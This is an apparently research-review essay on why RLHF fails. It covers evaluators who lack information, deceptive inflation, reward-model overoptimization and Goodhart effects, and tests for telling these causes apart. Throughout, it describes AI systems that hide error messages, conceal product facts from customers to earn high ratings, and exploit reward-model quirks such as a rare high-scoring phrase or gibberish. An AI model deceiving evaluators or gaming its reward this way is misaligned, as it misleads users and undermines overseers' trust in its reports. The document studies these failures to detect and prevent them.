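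Longer tasks can remove more of the ambiguity. In the NumPy example, other logs determine the value of every step involved in doing nothing after Python. This gives the value of one of the two explanations for a silent log, and the evaluator's average then determines the value of the other, so no ambiguity remains. In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains because successful installations with and without suppression produce the same log, so the evaluator's choices determine only a weighted average of their values. A learner could therefore place a high value on success with suppression. In one simulation, a learner that modelled the evaluator's beliefs correctly still hid its errors.

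Most people would dismiss target 2 immediately because they know that hardly anyone prefers false claims to true ones, but the comparisons don't contain that information. A learning system might also lean towards some targets for reasons outside the comparisons. Lang and Forré note that weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, relies on such leanings to reach the true target. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and means only that the labels aren't enough on their own to lead the model to that target.

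### Caring about what nobody observes

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's values apply to the same states of the world that the system deals with. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers a harder case. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks it the same as a world without one. If the person sees mass graves in pictures of other worlds and ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn to prefer worlds where the killing goes unreported.

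The example resembles deceptive inflation, but Wentworth's explanation is more general. People care about things they infer but never observe directly, such as whether the person behind a smile is happy. They also care about things they will never check, such as whether someone who went missing ten years ago is living a good life. In a later comment, Wentworth imagines customers paying to have names engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If someone removes the plaque just before launch, the customers don't get what they wanted, and they may never find out.

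Wentworth calls such quantities latent variables, meaning things that are in a person's model of the world but that the person can't observe directly. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the real world or in an AI's model of it. Sometimes they correspond to nothing, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. Wentworth considers the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

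Some readers rejected the premise, arguing that people care only about how things seem to them over time, and want a friend's happiness to be real because they would eventually discover a pretence. The plaque is a good counterexample because the loss still seems to matter even though nobody ever discovers it.

Others replied that a capable AI will understand what people mean by a word like "happy". Language models trained on human writing have made this reply more convincing, and it removes much of the worry about mismatched concepts. But it does little to address missing information. The television assistant's failure didn't depend on misunderstanding "8K", because the customer's rating would have rewarded the false claim even if the assistant had understood the term.

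In a review of the essay, Kosoy objects to treating a person as having one fixed model of the world. People learn, so their values have to make sense under many hypotheses, including ones in which ghosts don't exist. Kosoy suggests that an AI should adopt the person's prior beliefs along with their values, and help by observing and computing more than the person can.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, distinguishes several difficulties. People may be unable to evaluate their options, their behaviour may fit many different values, and the AI may not divide the world into the same things that people do. Demski illustrates the last difficulty with depression, which people often treat as a single hidden condition but many psychologists see as a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI that models only the cluster shouldn't try to convince people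 that they are cured, but it also shouldn't adopt a cruder model. Demski proposes that it use estimates that people have good reason to believe are accurate, much as a patient might trust an expert's diagnosis over their own.

This reply seems the most useful for RLHF because it separates tracking the truth from agreeing with the evaluator. A system rewarded for agreement can succeed by fooling people. But developers would still need a way to check that the estimates are accurate, because Demski's proposal only describes what to aim for.

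### Four kinds of inaccessible fact

Some information is unobservable in principle. Nobody can directly observe another person's experience, and nobody will inspect the spacecraft. Developers can't measure the information gap in these cases because no informed rating exists, so they can only use indirect evidence and accept that it might be wrong.

**Hidden by the set-up.** The suppressed error message and the television's product record both existed when the evaluator gave a rating. In an everyday example from Lang and colleagues, a chatbot searches the web and reads pages that the user never sees, and the user then gives its answer a thumbs up or down. In these cases the evaluator lacks the information because of how the developers designed the interface, so the developers can measure the gap fairly easily by showing the same evaluator what the system saw.

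Information can be missing because the outcome comes after the interaction. In Lang and colleagues' model, everything of value happens during the interaction. Liang and colleagues distinguish their work from that model by studying users who mispredict how an interaction will affect them later. An assistant recommending a university course may know as little about the outcome as the student does, whereas one that conceals a product record knows more than the customer. Training can still favour advice that makes the outcome sound promising.

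*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies Lang and colleagues' model to AI agents whose evaluators lack the time and capacity to assess everything the agents do. A log with thousands of lines may openly record the decisive error, but if the evaluator never reaches that line, the result is the same as if the agent had hidden it.

One failure can involve more than one kind of missing information. The television's product record was hidden at the time of the rating, but the customer could also have learned the resolution later by using the television.

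### Signs to look for

The evaluator who thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failed installation values that log at −3. If they look at the same log a week later, they will give it −3 again because they have learned nothing new. A million more comparisons would only make the estimate of −3 more precise. The value falls to −6 when someone shows them the suppressed error.

The first signs of missing information are that evaluators still rate the outputs highly when they look again, and that the failure persists as labels of the same kind accumulate. If the same evaluators disliked the outputs when they rated them directly, the learned score would be the more likely cause. Evaluators should have the same time and evidence for the second look as for the first. With more of either, they may discover facts that were too hard to check before, and their ratings may fall even though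 the original problem was missing information.

Stable ratings aren't enough to tell whether an evaluator lacks facts or has poor judgement, because an evaluator with a settled misconception will also make the same mistake each time. Showing the evaluator the facts helps to identify which problem it is.

Overjustification is harder to notice because ratings of the selected system don't change when evaluators learn more, since the assistant that openly tries a doomed installation has already shown them everything. To find the error, evaluators would also have to rate an assistant that stopped after installing the drivers. Its value would rise from −5.4 to 0 once they learned that it had hidden nothing.

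## What failure from overoptimizing a learned reward looks like

Lang and colleagues isolated missing information by assuming a perfect reward model. Gao and colleagues had already done the reverse in 2022, with an experiment in which only the reward model could be wrong. They replaced the human evaluators with a large reward model and treated its fixed scores, called *gold rewards*, as the true target. This gold model labeled pairs of answers, and a smaller proxy model learned from the labels.

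Both models receive the same prompt and answer, so no facts are hidden. The gold score is both the evaluator's rating and the target value, so the information gap and the judgement gap are zero by construction. Any difference between the proxy's score and the gold score is therefore a model gap.

### An experiment with nothing hidden

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score. On average, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

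One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it chose an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold model gave the tornado answer a low score without using any extra facts.

With 30,000 candidates, the winner was an answer about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores for single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The pothole answer also shows a weakness of the method, which defines the gold model's scores as correct. The gold model scored this answer above "A sponge", though few people would prefer it.

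Lambert describes a related test that starts from human preferences. Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on each half, optimized against one and scored the results with both. This reveals errors peculiar to one model, but not mistakes that the human labellers made consistently, because those would affect both halves.

### The fitted curves

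Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting system. With the starting system's average gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly further optimization erodes it. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies.

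The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the curve peaks at a KL divergence of 2, the whole gain is gone by 8. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, so it declines more gradually on this scale.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-N formula, which they settled on using results for up to 1,000 candidates, predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

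OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from the same year, reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning had typically reached a KL of about 10 before the true objective started to fall.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and fell more gently. The size of the system being optimized mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter system started with a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores.

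More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons left it unchanged. We should expect this if the problem is a badly fitted reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

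√(min{log M, K})

Whichever is smaller, log M or K, limits the gain.

### Why the data limit the gain

The theory behind this formula imagines a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

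σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, the first of which uses the KL budget. A system that ignores reward gets an average response. If another system's KL divergence from this one is at most K, a standard inequality limits its gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K). Intuitively, a budget of K is enough to pick the best of about e^K responses, and the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average.

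The second bound depends on the number of comparisons, M. These M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data gives no information about other responses, so choosing one of them yields an average reward. The system therefore can't do better than the best of about 2pM responses, which gives the second term.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a design can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of this upper bound when both K and the relevant data are large. The design picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals their full ranking.

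If M is 300,000 and p is 1%, the data limit the gain to about 4.2 standard deviations, however large the KL budget. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 4.7. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM), which is about 8 in this example. Doubling that budget would require squaring the number of relevant comparisons. This advice covers only how K should grow, because p is a simplification that nobody has measured for a real dataset.

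Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them off into 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 comparisons and the full set. They then used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts, and found the highest average gold score it reached.

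With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When random errors changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%. Formulas based on M or √M did much worse. The choice between √(log M) and plain log M is less certain, because a 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40%, and the two curves look almost alike over such a narrow range. Neither formula fitted significantly better for the smallest proxy, but √(log M) did for the two larger ones with noiseless labels.

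Aouad and colleagues' theorem explains why gains level off as the budget grows, but it doesn't support their claim that exceeding the recommended budget risks overoptimization. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the comparisons. Its average score for any system equals that system's average true reward, so a larger budget can never make the optimized system worse. For true reward to decline, the reward model must give confident high scores to responses that the data provide little information about.

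### A rare phrase with a high score

Suppose the quality of a system's responses follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores nearly all of them at exactly their true quality. But 1 response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the reward model score the response 10, although its true quality is −5. The evaluator would immediately reject the phrase and also score the response −5, so the whole 15-point error is a model gap.

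The reward model looks very accurate in ordinary tests. It ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly because only about 2 in every 1,000 include the phrase. Its average error across the starting system's responses is 0.015.

Best-of-N selection changes this because it picks a candidate with the phrase whenever there is one. The chance that at least one of N candidates contains the phrase is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1% for 10 candidates and 63% for 1,000. The table compares this reward model with one whose only fault is random noise that is independent of quality and has the same variance.

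| Candidates | KL divergence | Score with random noise | Quality with random noise | Score with rare phrase | Quality with rare phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

With random noise, quality keeps improving at half the rate of the score, as expected for the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. With the rare phrase, quality peaks at about 1.9 at around 50 candidates and then collapses. At 10 candidates, the reward model with the rare phrase is clearly better, so a developer who compared the two there would choose the one that fails as the number of candidates grows.

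In the rare-phrase case, the evaluator's ratings fall along with quality. In the product-feature example, best-of-N selection raised the ratings while true value fell. The score rises and the target falls in both cases, but the evaluator would object only in the first.

The example also suggests a reason for Aouad and colleagues' advice beyond their theorem. Best-of-N tends to find a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 responses when N reaches about 1,000. A set of 2,000 random comparisons would include the phrase about 4 times, and a set of 100,000 would include it about 200 times, which would probably be enough to teach the reward model that evaluators dislike it. Once N is much larger than the number of relevant comparisons, best-of-N selects responses too rare for the data to have covered. This rough argument leads to the same rule because the KL divergence of best-of-N grows with log N.

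Real reward models make this kind of mistake. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that a leading open reward model scored incoherent text above GPT-5's answers.

### Disappointment and decline

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. In the random-noise example, the winner is worse than its score suggests, but choosing from more candidates is still worthwhile.

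*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error adding the same constant to every score can't cause a decline either, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A decline depends on whether the errors favour bad responses among those with the highest scores.

Random noise is harmless in the table because it is independent of quality and rarely takes extreme values. If extreme values are more common, the target can fall even when the noise is independent of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the error is normally distributed. With a power-law error, where huge values are much more common, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. Such errors also limit how much a KL penalty can help.

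Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show what happens without independence. They treat best-of-N on problems with checkable answers as a race between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With few candidates, the higher average usually wins. With many, the contest is between extreme scores, where greater variation wins, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

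N = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. If right answers average one point more and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this happens at about 260 candidates. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, it happens at about 7. Small differences in spread therefore matter a great deal, and no single phrase has to be responsible.

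Yano and colleagues used several current reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, the pattern that leads to decline. Because they measured correctness directly, their results don't show whether people would have caught the wrong answers. Some of the reward models' error could be a judgement gap learned from their labels.

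True quality doesn't always decline as optimization pressure rises. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. They also state a theorem that, for best-of-N and similar methods, any true reward has at most one turning point. That seems too strong, because a small change to the example produces two. Suppose one response in a million contains a second phrase, and those responses have a score of 20 and a true quality of 5. Quality then rises to 1.9, falls to about −4.9 at 10,000 candidates, and climbs to nearly 5 by 10 million.

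Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether optimizing a proxy lowered the true reward in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. They varied the environment and the distance between the proxy and the true reward, and found a drop in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They generated the rewards at random, so we can't use this figure to estimate how often language models overoptimize, but it does show that optimizing an imperfect proxy often doesn't lower the true reward.

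A geometric argument explains why optimizing a proxy can eventually lower the true reward. The possible behaviours of a system form a shape with flat faces, and each reward increases in a particular direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both. When the system reaches a face, it can go no further that way and has to move along the face. This new direction still increases the proxy but may reduce the true reward. The direction changes again at each further face, and the true reward may start to fall after any of these changes.

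### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also centers on limits on what a system can do. In their model, people value several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. They prove that if optimizing the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could still shift resources from an omitted attribute to an included one.

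One of their examples is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feasible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Shifting resources towards those two increases the total at first. But if the minimum for each attribute is zero, the proxy is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1.

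Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below a given level, however low. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the set of feasible states with at least the given level of value must be *compact*. Compactness here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. They also prove that the guarantee fails without compactness.

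Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that optimizing proxies often ends badly but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In Neth's example, people value the sum of two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The proxy measures only x, so optimizing it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. From a starting point of 3 and 3, value falls from 6 to 4.25, but from 2 and 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimization will leave people worse off. The theorem applies only when an omitted feature can fall low enough, and here y stops at zero.

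Compactness also excludes too much, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the value in this example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than others. Optimizing the proxy leads to the same bad state as before, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy then can't lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. The example meets Actual Balance when it starts at 3 and 3, but not when it starts at 2 and 2.

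Actual Balance is the more useful condition for RLHF because developers can compare an optimized system with the one they started from. If the reward ignores accuracy, for example, they can ask whether any amount of friendliness would make up for the assistant being as inaccurate as possible, and for most uses it wouldn't. However, the result only describes where optimization ends up, and a real training run may stop while the system is still improving.

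Both arguments apply regardless of why the proxy omits a quality. The evaluator may have been unable to see it, as with the television's resolution, or the ratings may have reflected it but the reward model failed to learn it. Because the trade-offs are the same in both cases, a developer who finds that an omitted quality has collapsed still has to find out which of these caused the omission.

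## Tests that tell the two causes apart

An uninformed evaluator and an overoptimized reward model can both leave users worse off while the learned score keeps rising. The following procedure distinguishes the two causes.

1. Ask the evaluators who supplied the training data to rate outputs from before and after optimization, without telling them which are which. The reward model's scores minus these ratings give the model gap.
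2. Give the same evaluators the facts, outcomes or time they lacked, and give a control group equal time or irrelevant material. The extra change in ratings measures the information gap.
3. Compare the informed ratings with independent ground truth, where any exists. This gives the judgement gap.
4. Repeat these measurements at several levels of optimization pressure.
5. Retrain the system with better-informed evaluators and the same optimizer, and check whether the target improves.

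Retraining comes last because it costs the most, but it is also the only step that directly tests whether missing facts caused the failure.

### Asking the same evaluators again

The evaluators need the same instructions, time and evidence they had during training. Otherwise their ratings may change for reasons unrelated to the reward model. They should also rate outputs from before optimization. The reward model may already have been wrong about those, and the developer needs to know how much the gap between the model's scores and the evaluators' ratings has grown.

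Asking evaluators to compare answers makes it easier to put their ratings on the same scale as the reward model's scores. Suppose the reward model scores the optimized answer two points above the original answer to every prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, evaluators should prefer the optimized answer 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, that corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points, and the other 1.6 points are a model gap.

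OpenAI researchers ran a test like this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained systems to summarize Reddit posts, using an early reward model and a range of KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the systems' summaries with ones written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The labellers didn't need any new facts to reject these summaries, so this was a model gap.

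The researchers also found that the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often a separate group of people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. Overall, people preferred them 84% of the time and the reward model 83%. But when the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 63%, a gap that the average over all edits doesn't show.

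The system may still be failing even if the evaluators who supplied its training data approve of the optimized outputs. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), calls this kind of evaluation "perilous". The evaluators' approval shows that training has fitted their judgements, but those judgements may not capture what matters.

### Giving the evaluators the facts

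Ratings can fall on a second look because evaluators notice something they missed, or guess that a researcher who asks again expects a different answer. The control group measures these effects. Suppose ratings on a five-point scale fall from 3.8 to 2.6 after evaluators see the product record, but only from 3.8 to 3.5 in a control group that receives an equally long record of packaging dimensions. The second look accounts for 0.3 of the 1.2-point drop, so the information gap is 0.9.

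Evaluators should also see some alternatives that training rejected, such as the driver-installation assistant that stopped early, because the information gap may affect only the rejected ones.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of later information in the simulated marketplace that produced the television example. The marketplace has ten product categories, and in each task a customer chooses among three products or buys nothing. Each product has a price and eight features, and its record may confirm a feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. As in the television example, the customer needs a particular feature that only the chatbot can look up. In some tasks the customer also wants the lowest price.

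The main human study had 200 participants, each assigned to one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on standard feedback, which evaluators give at the end of the conversation. Another ten used a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, which evaluators give after learning how the purchase turned out. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, or make a decision. The researchers had generated the chatbot's replies in advance.

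After deciding, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

With the standard chatbot, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. The same people rated the same conversations on the same scale, so the 1.09-point drop measures an information gap fairly directly.

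Liang and colleagues describe no control group that received irrelevant facts. The customers of the hindsight-trained chatbot are a partial control, because they also gave a second rating after learning how their purchases turned out. Their average rating only rose from 3.69 to 3.71, so asking again doesn't seem to lower ratings by a whole point. But those customers mostly received better news, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop in the other customers' ratings came from learning that the chatbot had misled them and how much came from disappointment with the product.

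This matters more when outcomes depend on luck. A sensible investment can lose money, and a client may then blame an adviser who described the risk correctly. Showing evaluators what the adviser knew at the time, as well as the result, would help them tell bad advice from bad luck.

The 1.09 points may also leave out part of the information gap. People who bought nothing received no new information, so a customer the chatbot wrongly discouraged from buying would never have learned of the mistake. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have met it too.

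In one of the study's failure cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 model and said it was the only suitable option, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. Learning that the racks adjusted would have confirmed the customer's good opinion of the advice.

Users' ordinary feedback can provide a rough version of this test. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found that users rated these more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's suggestions in ways that didn't reflect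 their own values or intentions. Those users often expressed regret.

Missing information would produce this pattern, since users who discovered a problem gave lower ratings. It is weaker evidence than the marketplace study, though, because different people rated different conversations. The classifier also used expressions of regret to help identify harmful actions, so the low ratings partly result from how it selected the conversations.

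### Checking against ground truth

Informed evaluators can still be wrong, so the next test compares ratings with a measure that doesn't depend on opinion. In the marketplace, Liang and colleagues could calculate each purchase's utility from the product records. Immediate ratings of the standard chatbot did not correlate significantly with utility, but those of the hindsight-trained chatbot did, so customers' first impressions had become more informative.

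Summarization has no such record to check against. The researchers in the 2020 project instead defined their target as summaries they themselves considered good, which made their judgements the reference. In the 2019 project, researchers choosing the best of four summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired labellers 46% of the time. Random choice would give 25% agreement. The labellers rated the resulting summaries highly, while the researchers thought them fairly poor.

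This looks more like a judgement gap than an information gap because the labellers could read the source text, although haste may also have contributed. For the 2020 project, the researchers gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a sample of two-way comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

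When the evaluator is a language model, labels from another source matter just as much. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares ways to correct such a judge's scores using labelled data. The uncorrected scores failed in every comparison in both mathematics and biology. Correction helped, but no method was fully reliable in biology. A small labelled sample may therefore be enough to show that a judge is biased but not enough to remove the bias.

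### Why the shape of the curve isn't enough

A rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues found isn't enough to show that a reward model was overoptimized. The target can also fall when the reward model matches the evaluator perfectly, as in the product-feature example. It may also rise first, if early training makes answers clearer and later training adds false claims that evaluators can't detect.

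The marketplace study shows the harmful part of this pattern, since simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell as training on immediate feedback progressed. But in the Reddit study, the labellers themselves came to dislike the heavily optimized summaries. Plotting evaluators' ratings both before and after they learn the facts therefore helps tell the two causes apart.

| Measurement as pressure increases | Evaluator lacks facts, accurate reward model | Evaluator has the facts, overoptimized reward model |
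|---|---|---|
| Learned score | Rises | Rises |
| Evaluator's rating | Rises | May rise, then falls |
| Rating after learning the facts | May rise, then falls | Same as the ordinary rating |
| Target | May rise, then falls | May rise, then falls |

A real system may show both patterns. Repeating the measurements at several levels of optimization pressure shows which gap grows and whether one starts growing first. It can also show that an error in the ratings has little effect on the system.

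In an example from Sharma and colleagues, users gave higher ratings to conversations with a risk of distortion, but using a standard reward model to select from up to 32 answers did not substantially change the share of answers that carried this risk. The prompts were synthetic, and developers had trained the reward model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Choosing from 32 candidates also gives a KL divergence of only 2.5, so the result is weak evidence of what much stronger optimization would do.

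### Retraining with better-informed evaluators

If the failure happened because evaluators lacked facts, supplying those facts during training should reduce it. Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer in two shops and said which chatbot it preferred. For standard feedback, the simulated customer chose after reading the two conversations. For hindsight feedback, it first decided what to buy and learned whether the product met the requirement, then chose. Each consultancy task used 10,000 comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation.

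The researchers then trained chatbots on each kind of feedback with the same optimization methods. In simulated tests on 1,200 new tasks, hindsight feedback raised average utility from −0.71 to 0.18 with reinforcement learning and from −0.51 to 0.18 with DPO. In restaurant recommendations and course advice, too, standard feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

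The 200 human participants used chatbots that the researchers had trained with DPO, and the results were similar.

| Average result with human participants | Standard feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The regret rate is based on buyers' decisions to return their products. Customers initially rated the standard chatbot slightly higher, but it left them worse off on average than buying nothing would have.

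This is good evidence that missing information caused much of the failure, because the optimizer was the same and changing what the evaluator knew reversed the sign of the average utility. But the result doesn't rule out a model gap. DPO has no separate reward model, so the human study couldn't compare a learned score with people's ratings.

Using the same optimizer also doesn't guarantee the same optimization pressure. One kind of feedback may move its chatbot further from the starting point, and the chatbot that moves less could do less harm for that reason alone. A stronger experiment would compare the two chatbots at equal KL divergence from their starting points. It would also measure the model gap in both, because hindsight judgements may be easier or harder for a reward model to predict.

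It is also unclear how far the result generalizes. People evaluated the finished chatbots, but simulated evaluators supplied the training data. The simulation matched people well on preferences between shops and matched 95% of their actions, but it was checked on only ten scenarios. The main study also had ten scenarios, all short shopping tasks with prepared answers. Its very small p-values come from treating the 200 participants as independent, which overstates how many different situations the study covered. Still, the hindsight-trained chatbot consistently did better across those scenarios.

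### What a panel of judges can and can't reveal

Human evaluators are expensive, so developers may hope to find errors by asking several language models or reward models to score the same answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show which errors such a panel can detect. They divide a judge's error on an answer into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. If these parts are independent and the judges are equally accurate, a panel of J judges has

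error variance of the average = shared variance + individual variance / J

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's average. Its formula assumes that no judge is consistently more generous than the others on a given prompt.

If the shared and individual variances are both 0.5, a single judge has an error variance of 1. Averaging five judges reduces it to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, which is what about 1.7 independent judges would achieve. No number of judges can take it below 0.5.

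Disagreement can be a misleading guide to a panel's accuracy, as three panels of five judges show.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Individual judges are equally accurate in all three panels. The panel that disagrees most has the most accurate average, because its errors cancel.

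The judges' scores alone can't show how much error the judges share. Suppose five judges give an answer 7, 8, 7, 8 and 7 out of 10. The answer may deserve about 7.4, or it may deserve 3.4 and have a confident tone that leads every judge to score it four points too high. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. More judges of the same kind don't help, because their scores fit both explanations too.

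Disagreement can therefore reveal only the part of the model gap that is specific to one reward model, as in Anthropic's split-data test. If none of the judges can see the product record, they share the resulting information gap and may all recommend the wrong television.

Optimization then selects for whatever error remains. Suppose answer quality has a variance of 1, and quality and errors are independent and normally distributed. When a single judge picks the best of 32 answers, its score overstates the winner's quality by about 1.46 points on average. With the panel of five, the overstatement falls to 0.98. Even an unlimited panel would leave it at 0.85, because all its members share an error variance of 0.5.

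Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models. They estimated that four models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test on mathematics problems, five reward models together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average. No more elaborate way of combining their scores clearly beat a simple average. The system that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so these results may not carry over to stronger systems.

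### Using outside anchors

Finding an error that the judges share requires an anchor to compare their judgments against. In the marketplace, the product record can serve as one. For code, it might be a hidden set of tests, and for a medical answer, a specialist with plenty of time. An anchor can be imperfect, but its errors should be different from the judges' errors.

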